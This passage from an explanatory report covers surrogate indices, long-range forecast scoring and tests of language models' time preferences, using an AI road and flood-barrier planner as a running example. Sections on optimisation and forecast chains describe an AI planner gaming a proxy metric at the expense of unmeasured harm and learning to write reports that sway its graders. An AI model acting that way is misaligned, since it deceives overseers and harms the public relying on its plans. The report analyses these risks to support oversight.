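Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra maths point is associated with £150 more in yearly earnings at age 30, and each extra reading point with £100 more. The index predicts a gain of 4 × 150 + 2 × 100 = £800 a year. Without the index, a minister would have to guess how much a maths point matters compared with a reading point.

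### Three assumptions

The prediction is reliable only under three assumptions, which are written here with the following symbols. W is 1 for treated cases and 0 for the rest. S stands for the early measures, Y for the distant outcome, and X for characteristics known beforehand, such as age. P shows whether a case comes from the trial (E) or from the older data (O). The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

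- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E. Y(1) and S(1) are the results a case would have with the treatment, and Y(0) and S(0) the results without it. Among similar cases in the trial, receiving the treatment must have nothing to do with how well a case would have done anyway. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E. Once the analyst knows the early measures, knowing who received the treatment must add nothing to the prediction of the distant outcome. In practice, every route from the treatment to the outcome has to pass through the early measures.
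- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. Cases with the same early measures and characteristics must have the same pattern of distant outcomes in the trial and in the older data.

Surrogacy can fail in ways that are easy to miss. David McKenzie, in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, gives an example based on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Some women always work, some never do, and some work only while an employer receives the subsidy. In older records, women with jobs at 23 usually have jobs at 30, but mainly because of the women who always work. The subsidy raises employment at 23 only among the women who depend on it, so an index based on those records would predict a lasting gain that may not occur.

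Athey and colleagues prove that an analyst cannot tell from the two data sets alone whether the assumptions hold, because no case in either set has both a known treatment and a known distant outcome.

### Six quarters in place of nine years

Researchers can test the method on an old trial by hiding its long-term results and checking whether the index recovers them. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside compared 4,405 participants with 1,040 people who could not use the programme's extra services. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

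For the older data, the researchers used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and ignored who had received training there. The index predicted an effect of 1.1 points using only the first quarter after the programme began, and 6.1 points using six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records. The gains faded, so assuming that the average effect of those six quarters would last would have given an estimate of 11.7 points, nearly double the true effect.

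The index also gave a less noisy estimate than the long-term data. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves an estimate, was 35 per cent smaller according to the paper's abstract. (The main results suggest a larger reduction, with standard errors of 0.6 points for the index and 1.2 for the full nine years.) The index is less noisy because it leaves out much of the later luck in people's working lives that is unrelated to the training.

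This is a good result, but the set-up helped, because the distant outcome was the average over all 36 quarters and the six early quarters made up a sixth of it. Comparability also failed its statistical test, since people with the same early record did about one point worse in Riverside than elsewhere. The prediction may still have been accurate because a gap that is equal for everyone cancels out when the analyst subtracts the control group's average from the treated group's.

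The surrogacy assumption passed the test at six quarters, but Athey and colleagues could run that test only because they had the long-term results they were withholding. Without the assumption, the same six quarters of data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4 points. Most of the index's precision therefore comes from an assumption that an overseer would have to accept before the long-term results were known.

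### Nine trials in development economics

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials with outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan. The main analysis used each trial's own control group as the older data, which made comparability most likely to hold.

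The index understated long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation is the typical spread of an outcome between people). The average true effect was only 0.105 standard deviations, so the index captured about half of it. Bernard and colleagues suggest that this happened because the early measures miss some of the ways a treatment helps, and because prediction models pull unusually good outcomes towards the average.

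The index's standard errors averaged 52 per cent of those from the long-term data, but greater precision helps only if the estimate is centred near the true effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.105 and long-term data would measure it with a standard error of 0.03. An index with the average bias and the average gain in precision would give 0.055, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.02 to 0.09, which excludes the true effect.

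In the older data, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, and higher correlations did not go with less bias in the estimated effect. An AI system's excellent record of predicting outcomes in historical data therefore does not show that it can judge a new plan, because many things that predict an outcome are not things the plan changes.

The evidence on longer gaps between early measures and outcomes was inconclusive. Researchers also tend to follow up trials that showed strong early effects, so the index may do worse on ordinary trials.

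The index can overestimate a new treatment's benefits, so reading it as a reasonable lower bound, as Bernard and colleagues suggest, is risky as a general rule. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes this error, which arises when the older data include further investments made after the early measures. The index then attributes the results of those investments to the early measures.

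### When the prediction has the wrong sign

A road authority in an invented case is considering an AI system's maintenance plan. In a trial, the plan cuts visible defects by 10 per kilometre, and older data link each defect avoided to £2,000 saved by year 30. The index predicts a saving of 10 × 2,000 = £20,000 per kilometre. But the plan also traps water under the road. The damage costs £35,000 per kilometre and leaves no early sign, so the true result is

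20,000 − 35,000 = −£15,000.

The trial counted the defects correctly, and £2,000 was a fair average for past repairs. The defect count failed as a surrogate for cost because the water adds to the cost in a way that doesn't involve visible defects. Collecting more data on defects would make the prediction more precise without correcting this error.

A treatment can improve an early sign, or surrogate, and still make the final outcome worse, even when a better surrogate improves the outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, which Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) define in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts a fatal example, in which a drug won approval because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac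 death.

Surrogates can also work well. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes the diabetes drug Jardiance, which US regulators approved for its effect on blood glucose and which was later found to reduce cardiovascular deaths. By contrast, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab cleared plaque from the brain but did not help patients.

Online platforms have far more experience with short tests than any public body. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The exceptions cluster in a few areas, such as pricing and the quality of content. When Facebook removed some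 quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

The low rate of reversals was observed mostly in modest changes to familiar products, over months. The road plan is more like the Facebook case, since it improves what people can see early but worsens something that takes longer to show. There is also less evidence about harmful changes than helpful ones, because platforms usually stop the obviously bad ones before long-term results exist.

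### Why optimisation makes failures likelier

Suppose an AI planner compares many plans and recommends the one with the highest index. Each plan's index is its true value plus an error, so the recommended plan tends to have both a high true value and an error in its favour. Assume that true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of £10,000, and that the errors are independent and have the same distribution. With 1,000 plans, the recommended plan will on average have an index of about £46,000 and a true value of about £23,000. With only 10 plans, the averages are about £22,000 and £11,000. The larger search still finds a better plan on average, but the index overstates that plan's value by about twice as much.

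Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true benefits, optimising harder first stops helping and then makes the true result worse. Trapped water is an error of this kind. A crew that tries three familiar repairs will probably never find a method that hides cracks while ruining the foundations, but a planner that searches thousands of designs may well find one and rank it first.

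A planner that gets credit for fewer defects but none for dry foundations also has a reason to move money from drains to surfaces. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must under-invest in the aspects of quality they omit. The planner need not intend to deceive anyone, and the pressure is the same whether the optimisation happens while it runs or earlier, in training on an overseer's approval.

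In the older road data, fewer defects may have meant cheaper roads because crews were clearing drains as well as filling cracks. Once a planner targets defects directly, fewer defects may no longer mean cheaper roads. Participants in the platform workshop called this "metric gaming". Engagement after 7 days may predict engagement after 60, but a team can raise the 7-day figure by sending every user a notification every seven days, without improving the product.

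Adding more early measures helps, since a plan then has to do well on several measures at once, but the planner can still exploit whatever remains unmeasured. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that optimisation does not make every proxy harmful, and concludes that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will guide. An index that worked for plans written by engineers has not been validated for plans an AI selected because they scored well on it.

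### One-off projects and very long horizons

The method suits repeated decisions, such as road repairs, training courses and changes to a website, but the river barrier is a single project. There is no identical city without a barrier, so the board has no control group from which to estimate the barrier's effect on any early measure. The older data would have to come from barriers finished a century ago, with different materials and sea conditions. Even the longest trial that Bernard and colleagues examined covered only a fifth of that time.

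*Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) sets a related condition, that analysts should evaluate the index only where the older data cover the early measures they observe. If the barrier's gates close twice as often in their first decade as any gates in the records, a computer will still produce a prediction of wear, but it will depend on the shape of the curve the analysts chose to fit.

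Early tide readings show whether the sea is rising fast, which the board needs to know for the upgrade. They are not a surrogate for the barrier's benefits, because they give no evidence of how well the barrier will work.

Some parts of the project, such as gates, seals and pumps, are also used in many ports and canals, whose records may link wear in year two to failure in year twenty. For the barrier as a whole, the board will have to rely on engineering models and on forecasts by people or AI.

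### What an overseer should ask for

Before approving a proposal that relies on a surrogate index, the overseer should ask for the following in addition to an estimate and a standard error.

- An account of how the plan works, from someone who did not build the index. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* passes on three questions from the statistician VanderWeele. Might the plan do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might some other factor explain why the surrogate and the outcome went together in the past? Might the plan change the surrogate for different people from those whose outcomes depend on it? A drainage engineer could answer yes to the first question about the road plan just by studying the design.
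- A record of earlier predictions beside what happened, for decisions of the same kind. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that one accurate prediction does not show that the index will work in other studies. The record should include abandoned projects and count the predictions that had the wrong sign.
- The size of hidden effect that would reverse the recommendation. For the road plan it is £20,000 per kilometre. If the other two assumptions hold and the hidden effect is no larger than some amount c, the formulas of Athey and colleagues put the true effect within c of the index. An engineer who cannot rule out £35,000 of hidden damage or benefit should therefore report a range from −£15,000 to £55,000.
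- A test of how far the old relationship could shift. Hsiao and colleagues simulate many versions of the link between surrogate and outcome, each a limited distance from the one in the earlier study, and record how often the treatment turns out harmful. If small shifts are enough, the overseer should treat even the sign of the effect as unknown.
- A comparison of the AI's top-ranked plans with ordinary ones on things the index leaves out. An unexplained cut in spending on drains would be reason enough to send the road plan back.

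The index should be simple enough for the overseer to see which early measure produced the result. Platform experts generally preferred simple indices for this reason, and the findings from the nine trials do little to justify using a less clear index because it predicts old data better.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are very valuable for checking an index. If the road authority goes ahead, it could pick some stretches at random, maintain them in the old way and compare costs for 30 years. The board changes every four years, so seven later boards would have to keep maintaining those stretches in the old way, even while the rest of the network appeared to be in better condition.

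## Using forecasts that will not be settled in time

The river board's decision depends heavily on the AI planner's forecast of a 30 per cent chance of a fast rise in sea level. A forecast resolves when somebody can compare it with what happened, which for this one will be around year 20, long after the first board has gone. The board can still ask how well people and AI systems have forecast that far ahead before. It can also arrange for later, better-informed forecasters to grade the forecast well before year 20.

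### Twenty-five-year forecasts that came due

Hardly anyone has scored probability forecasts over decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In each round they estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country and chose probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The researchers counted people who worked professionally on a topic as experts on it and compared them with well-educated people from other fields.

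The main measure was the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table includes two mechanical rules for comparison. One always forecasts no change, and the other always forecasts the true frequency of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

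| Question | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

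Experts were better than non-experts at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. For the countries that did so within 25 years, the experts had given an average probability of 72 per cent and the non-experts 52 per cent. The experts also raised fewer false alarms. They were no better at forecasting border changes, giving 37 per cent to the changes that happened, against 41 per cent from the non-experts. As the forecast period lengthened, errors about borders also grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on engineering principles, which experts understand much better than they understand why borders move.

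If that explanation is right, the river board can trust a sea-level forecast, which depends on physics, more than a forecast that a council in year 20 will find £600 million for the upgrade.

The study is small, and its designers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Forecasters could not choose a probability between 0 and 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. The experts kept their advantage when the researchers treated only the three actual cases (India, Pakistan and North Korea) as hard questions, which suggests that they could do more than dismiss Sweden and Brazil. The researchers also extended the error curves beyond 25 years and projected that border forecasts would become no better than guessing after about 50 years, but this is weak evidence because the curves are based on only three time points.

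Two of the findings are easy to apply. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, and the gain was largest at 25 years. Forecasters also tended to underestimate how much risk accumulates. A steady 10 per cent chance in each five-year period gives a 41 per cent chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵), but most people who started at 10 per cent or more raised their later figures by less than a steady risk would imply. An overseer can check in a few minutes whether an AI planner's forecasts contain the same mistake.

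### Why older forecasts are little help

Luke Muehlhauser looked for a larger body of evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that relies on long-range forecasts. The resulting report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, describes a disappointing search in which he found few old forecasts with records that anyone could score.

Many past forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, one forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no level of accuracy. Others were precise but hard to check. In 1967, somebody predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers trying to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

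Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so it is usually unclear whether they were overconfident. Someone who was right half the time was overconfident if they claimed 90 per cent confidence, but not if they claimed 50. Nobody can tell whether a correct forecast took any skill without also having a simple forecast from the same date to compare it with, such as a continuation of the existing trend.

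### AI forecasters over short periods

AI systems have almost caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the summer 2026 season, the bots finished only 0.26 points per question behind, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935; Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). They had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

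In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled humans on its test, ForecastBench (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

These comparisons cover months, or a couple of years at most. Metaculus published its summer scores on 1 December, so the questions must have opened and closed within a few months. ForecastBench began only in 2024. Asking a current model to forecast 2022 as if from 1997 would not test long-range forecasting, because its training data include what happened. The human standard is also mostly short-range. According to Open Philanthropy, most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament that identified unusually accurate "superforecasters", were made one to six months ahead.

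The river board can therefore treat the planner's 30 per cent much as it would treat the same number from a very good human forecaster, who also has no track record of forecasting twenty years ahead.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score has this property. Suppose a board member believes the chance of a fast rise is 30 per cent and reports f. The expected penalty is

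0.30 × (1 − f)² + 0.70 × f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.30)²,

which is lowest when f is 0.30. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without the square, it would average 0.30 + 0.40f. The same person would then do best by reporting zero, and the board would hear that there was no risk.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, so it penalises people much more heavily than the Brier score does for dismissing something that then occurs. If the sea does rise fast, a forecast of 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes. The nuclear experts in their study rated nuclear war less likely than the non-experts did and scored better because none occurred, but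 a war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed that ranking.

Either rule needs an outcome to compare the forecast with. Several researchers have tried using other people's forecasts in its place.

### Scoring one panel against another

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide good forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the median forecast of another group. If forecasters know that the other group is careful and accurate, their best way to predict its median is to work out the true answer. The paper traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to people guessing which faces others will find prettiest. It also credits Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004, a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check, and a 2014 analysis by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen of paying people for agreement.

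In the first of two studies, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, a little under four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on what happened, and another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes did not depend on accuracy. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored against the panel and −0.34 for the control group. A second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, slightly favoured scoring on outcomes (−0.61 against −0.51). Over four weeks, then, scoring forecasters against a good panel motivated them nearly as well as scoring them on outcomes.

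In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many American lives each of 13 Covid-19 policies would save. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research supported some of these rankings, including the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to ranking a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single measure.

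The forecasters also estimated total deaths, which could be checked later. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For all of 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasters can agree closely about which policy is better while sharing a large error about the size of the problem.

Forecasters may also agree because none of them has put work into the question. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who share a prize if they give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. All three can say zero and collect it. The proposed remedy is to include people known to work hard on every question, so that the others have to match a careful answer. In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 exercise, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed.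 The other seven said their reported forecasts differed from their beliefs by an average of 15 per cent.

### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, and the price serves as a forecast. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) reports experiments with markets that can settle without such an event, intended partly for long-term forecasts. In the simplest version, the market pays traders according to its own final price, so anyone who can move that price can also decide whose forecasts count as correct.

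There is little practical evidence for this version. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes how researchers ran a market on whether scientific results would replicate, and settled it on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market turned out to be right about 75 per cent of the time. But the traders had expected it to settle on the replication results, so its accuracy is no evidence that self-resolving markets work.

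Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and report a probability. After each report, there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns or loses money according to whether they moved the forecast towards the final one, r:

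payment = r × ln(new ÷ old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old)).

Someone who raises the forecast from 30 to 40 per cent earns 0.067 if the final forecast is 50 per cent and loses 0.066 if it is 20 per cent.

Forecasters near the end receive a flat fee because they could otherwise sway the final forecast and be paid for agreeing with it. Everyone else must be followed by enough forecasters who add information to dilute any false report. Suppose each later forecaster has an independent clue that points the right way 80 per cent of the time. The paper's formula then guarantees that, after 21 of them, the expected final forecast will be within one percentage point of the first forecaster's honest belief, whatever that person reported.

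Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under these conditions, so nobody gains by lying while the others are honest. The proof assumes rational forecasters who start from the same prior beliefs and whose clues are independent given the truth. An online market could find 21 such people in a day, but if the forecasters were overseers who reported once every five years, collecting 21 reports would take more than a century.

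### A chain of overseers

The river board could use a simpler arrangement. The first overseer puts the chance that the barrier needs its upgrade at 30 per cent. Five years later the successor, who has seen more tide readings, says 40 per cent. The first overseer's penalty is the squared difference,

(0.30 − 0.40)² = 0.01.

The successor's 40 per cent is then compared with the next overseer's forecast, and the last forecast in the chain is compared with what the sea did.

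Forecasters have discussed chains of prediction markets in which traders in each market predict the price in the next. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described how to train a machine on the same principle. For example, the machine can correct Monday's forecast of Saturday's weather using Tuesday's forecast, without waiting for Saturday.

The chain rewards honesty if the successor is honest, knows at least as much as the first overseer, and works from the evidence without relying on the first overseer's number. If the first overseer reports f and the successor will report S, the expected penalty is

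(f − average of S)² + variance of S.

The first overseer controls only f, so the best report is the average of what the successor might say. If the successor is honest and better informed, that average equals the first overseer's current belief, because anyone who expects to raise an estimate later already has reason to raise it now.

Suppose the first overseer sees a 25 per cent chance that new readings will lead the successor to forecast 60 per cent, and a 75 per cent chance that the forecast will be 20 per cent. The weighted average is 30 per cent. Reporting 30 per cent gives an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.30² + 0.75 × 0.10² = 0.03, while reporting either 20 or 40 per cent gives 0.04.

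The result changes if the successor knows less than the first overseer. If a survey raised the first overseer's estimate from 20 to 30 per cent and is then lost, the successor will say 20 per cent on average. An overseer who expects this will do better by reporting 20 per cent now.

### Errors that every overseer shares

Suppose the true chance of a fast sea-level rise is 60 per cent, but every overseer relies on the same ocean model, which gives 30 per cent. Each successor repeats that forecast, so every penalty before the outcome is known is zero. If the sea rises fast, only the last forecaster is penalised, by (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, and the earlier ones keep their perfect scores. The pandemic forecasters' shared underestimate would have gone unnoticed in the same way if nobody had counted the deaths.

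AI could make such errors more common, since overseers may consult different models trained on much the same text. The board therefore needs a comparison from outside the chain. It could ask for yearly forecasts of the tide readings, which can soon be checked, and have a separate panel forecast year 20 with a different ocean model. Bad yearly forecasts would be a clear warning, though good ones would not prove that the twenty-year forecast is right, for the same reasons that an early surrogate can mislead.

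### When forecasters can influence their successors

If a successor copies the first overseer's number, the first overseer's penalty is zero, whatever the number is. A successor who makes an honest effort can still be misled. Suppose the successor trusts the first report and adjusts it after seeing one new clue that is right 80 per cent of the time. A first overseer who believes 30 per cent and reports it has an expected penalty of 0.067. Reporting 5 per cent instead lowers the expected penalty to 0.007, because the successor then ends up at either 17 or 1 per cent, both close to the false report.

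Srinivasan and colleagues identify this incentive to push the next forecaster towards certainty. The incentive disappears when a forecast is scored against a much later one that draws on many independent clues. If those clues have settled the question, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21 and the false one 0.27. But a chain with a review every five years has only four reviews by year 20.

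A more practical solution is to pass on the evidence but seal the earlier forecast. The successor receives every survey, model run and tide record, writes down a forecast, and only then opens the earlier one. Withholding the evidence too would bring back the problem of the missing survey.

Sealing a forecast does not help if the first overseer appoints the successor or writes a one-sided summary of the evidence. In either case, a separate panel should make the forecast used for scoring, especially if anyone's pay depends on it. An AI planner trained to minimise penalties based on these forecasts could also learn to write reports that sway whoever grades it, which is one reason rewarding an AI on predicted outcomes is risky.

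### A record that strangers can score

Forecasters could easily have written down most of what Muehlhauser found missing from old forecasts at the time they made them. For the barrier, the file should contain the following.

- A question with an answer whatever the board decides. "Will the smaller barrier need its upgrade?" has no answer if the city builds the full one. A better question is whether the average high tide at the harbour gauge in years 16 to 20 will be at least 12 centimetres above its average in the five years before approval.
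- A clear statement of whether the forecast is about when something will first happen or about how things will stand on a given date. A 1975 forecast described the deep-space antennas that would be in use in 1985. Assessors later marked it as 13 years out, because the description was already true in 1972.
- The source of the data and a substitute. Somebody may move the gauge or stop maintaining it, so the file should name a second gauge and explain how to convert between the two.
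- The probability, as exactly as the forecaster can give it, with the date and the evidence behind it. If an AI system produced the number, the file also needs the model's name and version, the instructions it received and its full output.
- A simple rival forecast from the same day, such as a continuation of the past thirty years' trend. Later readers can then see whether the planner added anything.
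- A way to settle disputes. For one question about a disputed energy technology, Metaculus named two people to judge the answer and three physicists to decide if they disagreed. That works over a few years. Over twenty, the file should name offices, such as the head of the national tide service, and say who takes over if an office closes.
- The scoring rule, the dates of the intermediate comparisons, and the office with the duty and the budget to carry them out. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range forecasting studies had ever gone back to check the results.

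## Checking and shaping the AI system's own time horizon

A board can adopt an official discount rate and still get advice from an AI planner that weighs the future differently. Even if the planner uses the board's rate in its arithmetic, a bias toward the short or long term could affect which options it lists or how it describes a cost in year 20. The board can test for this before it relies on a recommendation. The company that trains the planner has more influence than the board, because its training rewards affect how far ahead the planner learns to plan.

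### Inferring a time preference from choices

Researchers infer a model's time preference by offering it many choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They raise the later reward until the model switches to it. The indifference point is the later sum at which the model is equally likely to pick either option. A model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,200 in a year values the later sum at about 83 per cent of its face value.

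The researchers then fit a curve through the indifference points for several delays. They usually compare the appraiser's present-value formula with a constant rate r, which is called exponential, with a hyperbolic one for a reward that arrives after t years:

hyperbolic value = amount ÷ (1 + kt)

Under the hyperbolic formula, which describes human choices better, the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. With r and k both at 0.2, the two formulas give the same value for a reward one year away. To give up $1,000 now for a reward in five years, an exponential discounter would want $2,488 and a hyperbolic one $2,000. The hyperbolic discounter values a reward 100 years away at 1/21 of its face value, and the exponential discounter at about one 83-millionth.

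Hyperbolic discounting can also cause reversals like those of the board whose members disagreed about the rate.

### What the tests found

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and an exponential curve fitted them badly. The hyperbolic fit also improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the curve does not establish that by itself, because a hyperbolic discounter with a high discount rate gives later sums very little weight. The main analysis also left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

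Models are often inconsistent in their choices about time. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 on choices involving delays of up to 180 days. People normally want a bigger premium for a longer wait, but most of these models did not show that pattern. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. The fitted results for Qwen3-4B implied that it needed less compensation for waiting longer. Letting models reason before they answered made them more consistent on general tests of rational choice, but it did not reliably fix their choices about time.

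Telling an AI planner to think long-term may not make it do so. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. It measured how much each model's estimated discount factor (the share of its value that a delayed reward keeps) changed when the model was told to be future-oriented instead of present-oriented. The questions allowed a maximum difference of 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it, and GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented. The two responsive models also favoured later rewards in the role of a finance minister and sooner ones in an imagined national disaster. A role description can therefore change how a planner weighs time even if it doesn't mention a discount rate.

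The longest delays appear in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* by Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), who gave 30 models 960 investment questions each. One option paid $20,000 in six months and the other paid at least $100,000 in ten years. Most questions also set a deadline, from one month to 50 years away, for the investment to pay out. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the six-month option could meet it.

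Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still picked the ten-year option in about half of those cases, and its choice depended almost entirely on which option came first. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The Claude models seem to have followed a simple rule, because they almost always took the early payment when the deadline was under ten years and the late one when it was exactly ten. When there was no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the ten-year option 94 per cent of the time if it came second and 17 per cent if it came first. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 96 and 92 per cent, so its preference for the ten-year option depended much less on the order.

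| Study | Models | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o and other models with consistent answers | $1,000 now, or $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano, Grok-3, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, DeepSeek-Reasoner, two Llama 3.1 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3, two Qwen3 models | About 20 cents, over weeks |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3 (4B and 8B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Olmo 3 (7B) | $6 to $85, within 180 days |
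| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | 30 models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen3 versions | $20,000 in six months, or $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also copied internal signals from one run of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 into another and recorded when this changed the model's choice. The components that most affected this choice were in the second half of the network. There, the model's internal states represented time spans in order, from seconds to centuries, but just before the model began its answer, this detail was reduced to a preference for "short" or "long". Adding a constructed signal to one layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, though stronger signals made the text worse. This is early work on one small model, and an overseer would need access to a planner's internals to try anything similar.

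### From small sums to public projects

These choices may not reveal much about decisions on a flood barrier. People's choices between sums of money depend on whether they need cash, whether they trust the payer, and what they could earn by investing. A public discount rate depends on economic growth and on what one generation owes another.

The numbers also transfer badly to long-term decisions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models a standard 27-question test designed for people. The Claude and Gemini models tested had a k of 0.0016 per day, compared with about 0.013 for the human comparison group. They look very patient by comparison, but they would still take money now unless waiting a year increased it by at least 58 per cent. If the same curve held for twenty years, the river barrier's £600 million upgrade would have a present value of £47 million, less than a third of its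 value at a 7 per cent discount rate.

Even the short-term figure may be unstable. On the same questionnaire, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025. When the researchers searched for the exact delayed sum at which it would switch to waiting, the median k was about seven times higher. When the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, it had a switching point on only 10 of the 27 questions, although the delayed reward went up to 20 times the immediate one. In one case it took $31 today over $620 in a week, citing immediate needs.

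The studies are more useful as a warning than as a source of discount rates. If swapping two options reverses a model's choice about $20,000, a board has good reason to check whether the same happens with choices about its barrier. Consistent answers about money are weaker evidence, because the model may treat a public project differently. The board should therefore test the planner on the project itself.

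### A test the board can run

Since the smaller barrier wins at every rate in the original river barrier case, the board needs a test version in which the answer depends on the rate. If the chance of a fast rise is 50 per cent, the smaller barrier's expected cost in millions of pounds is
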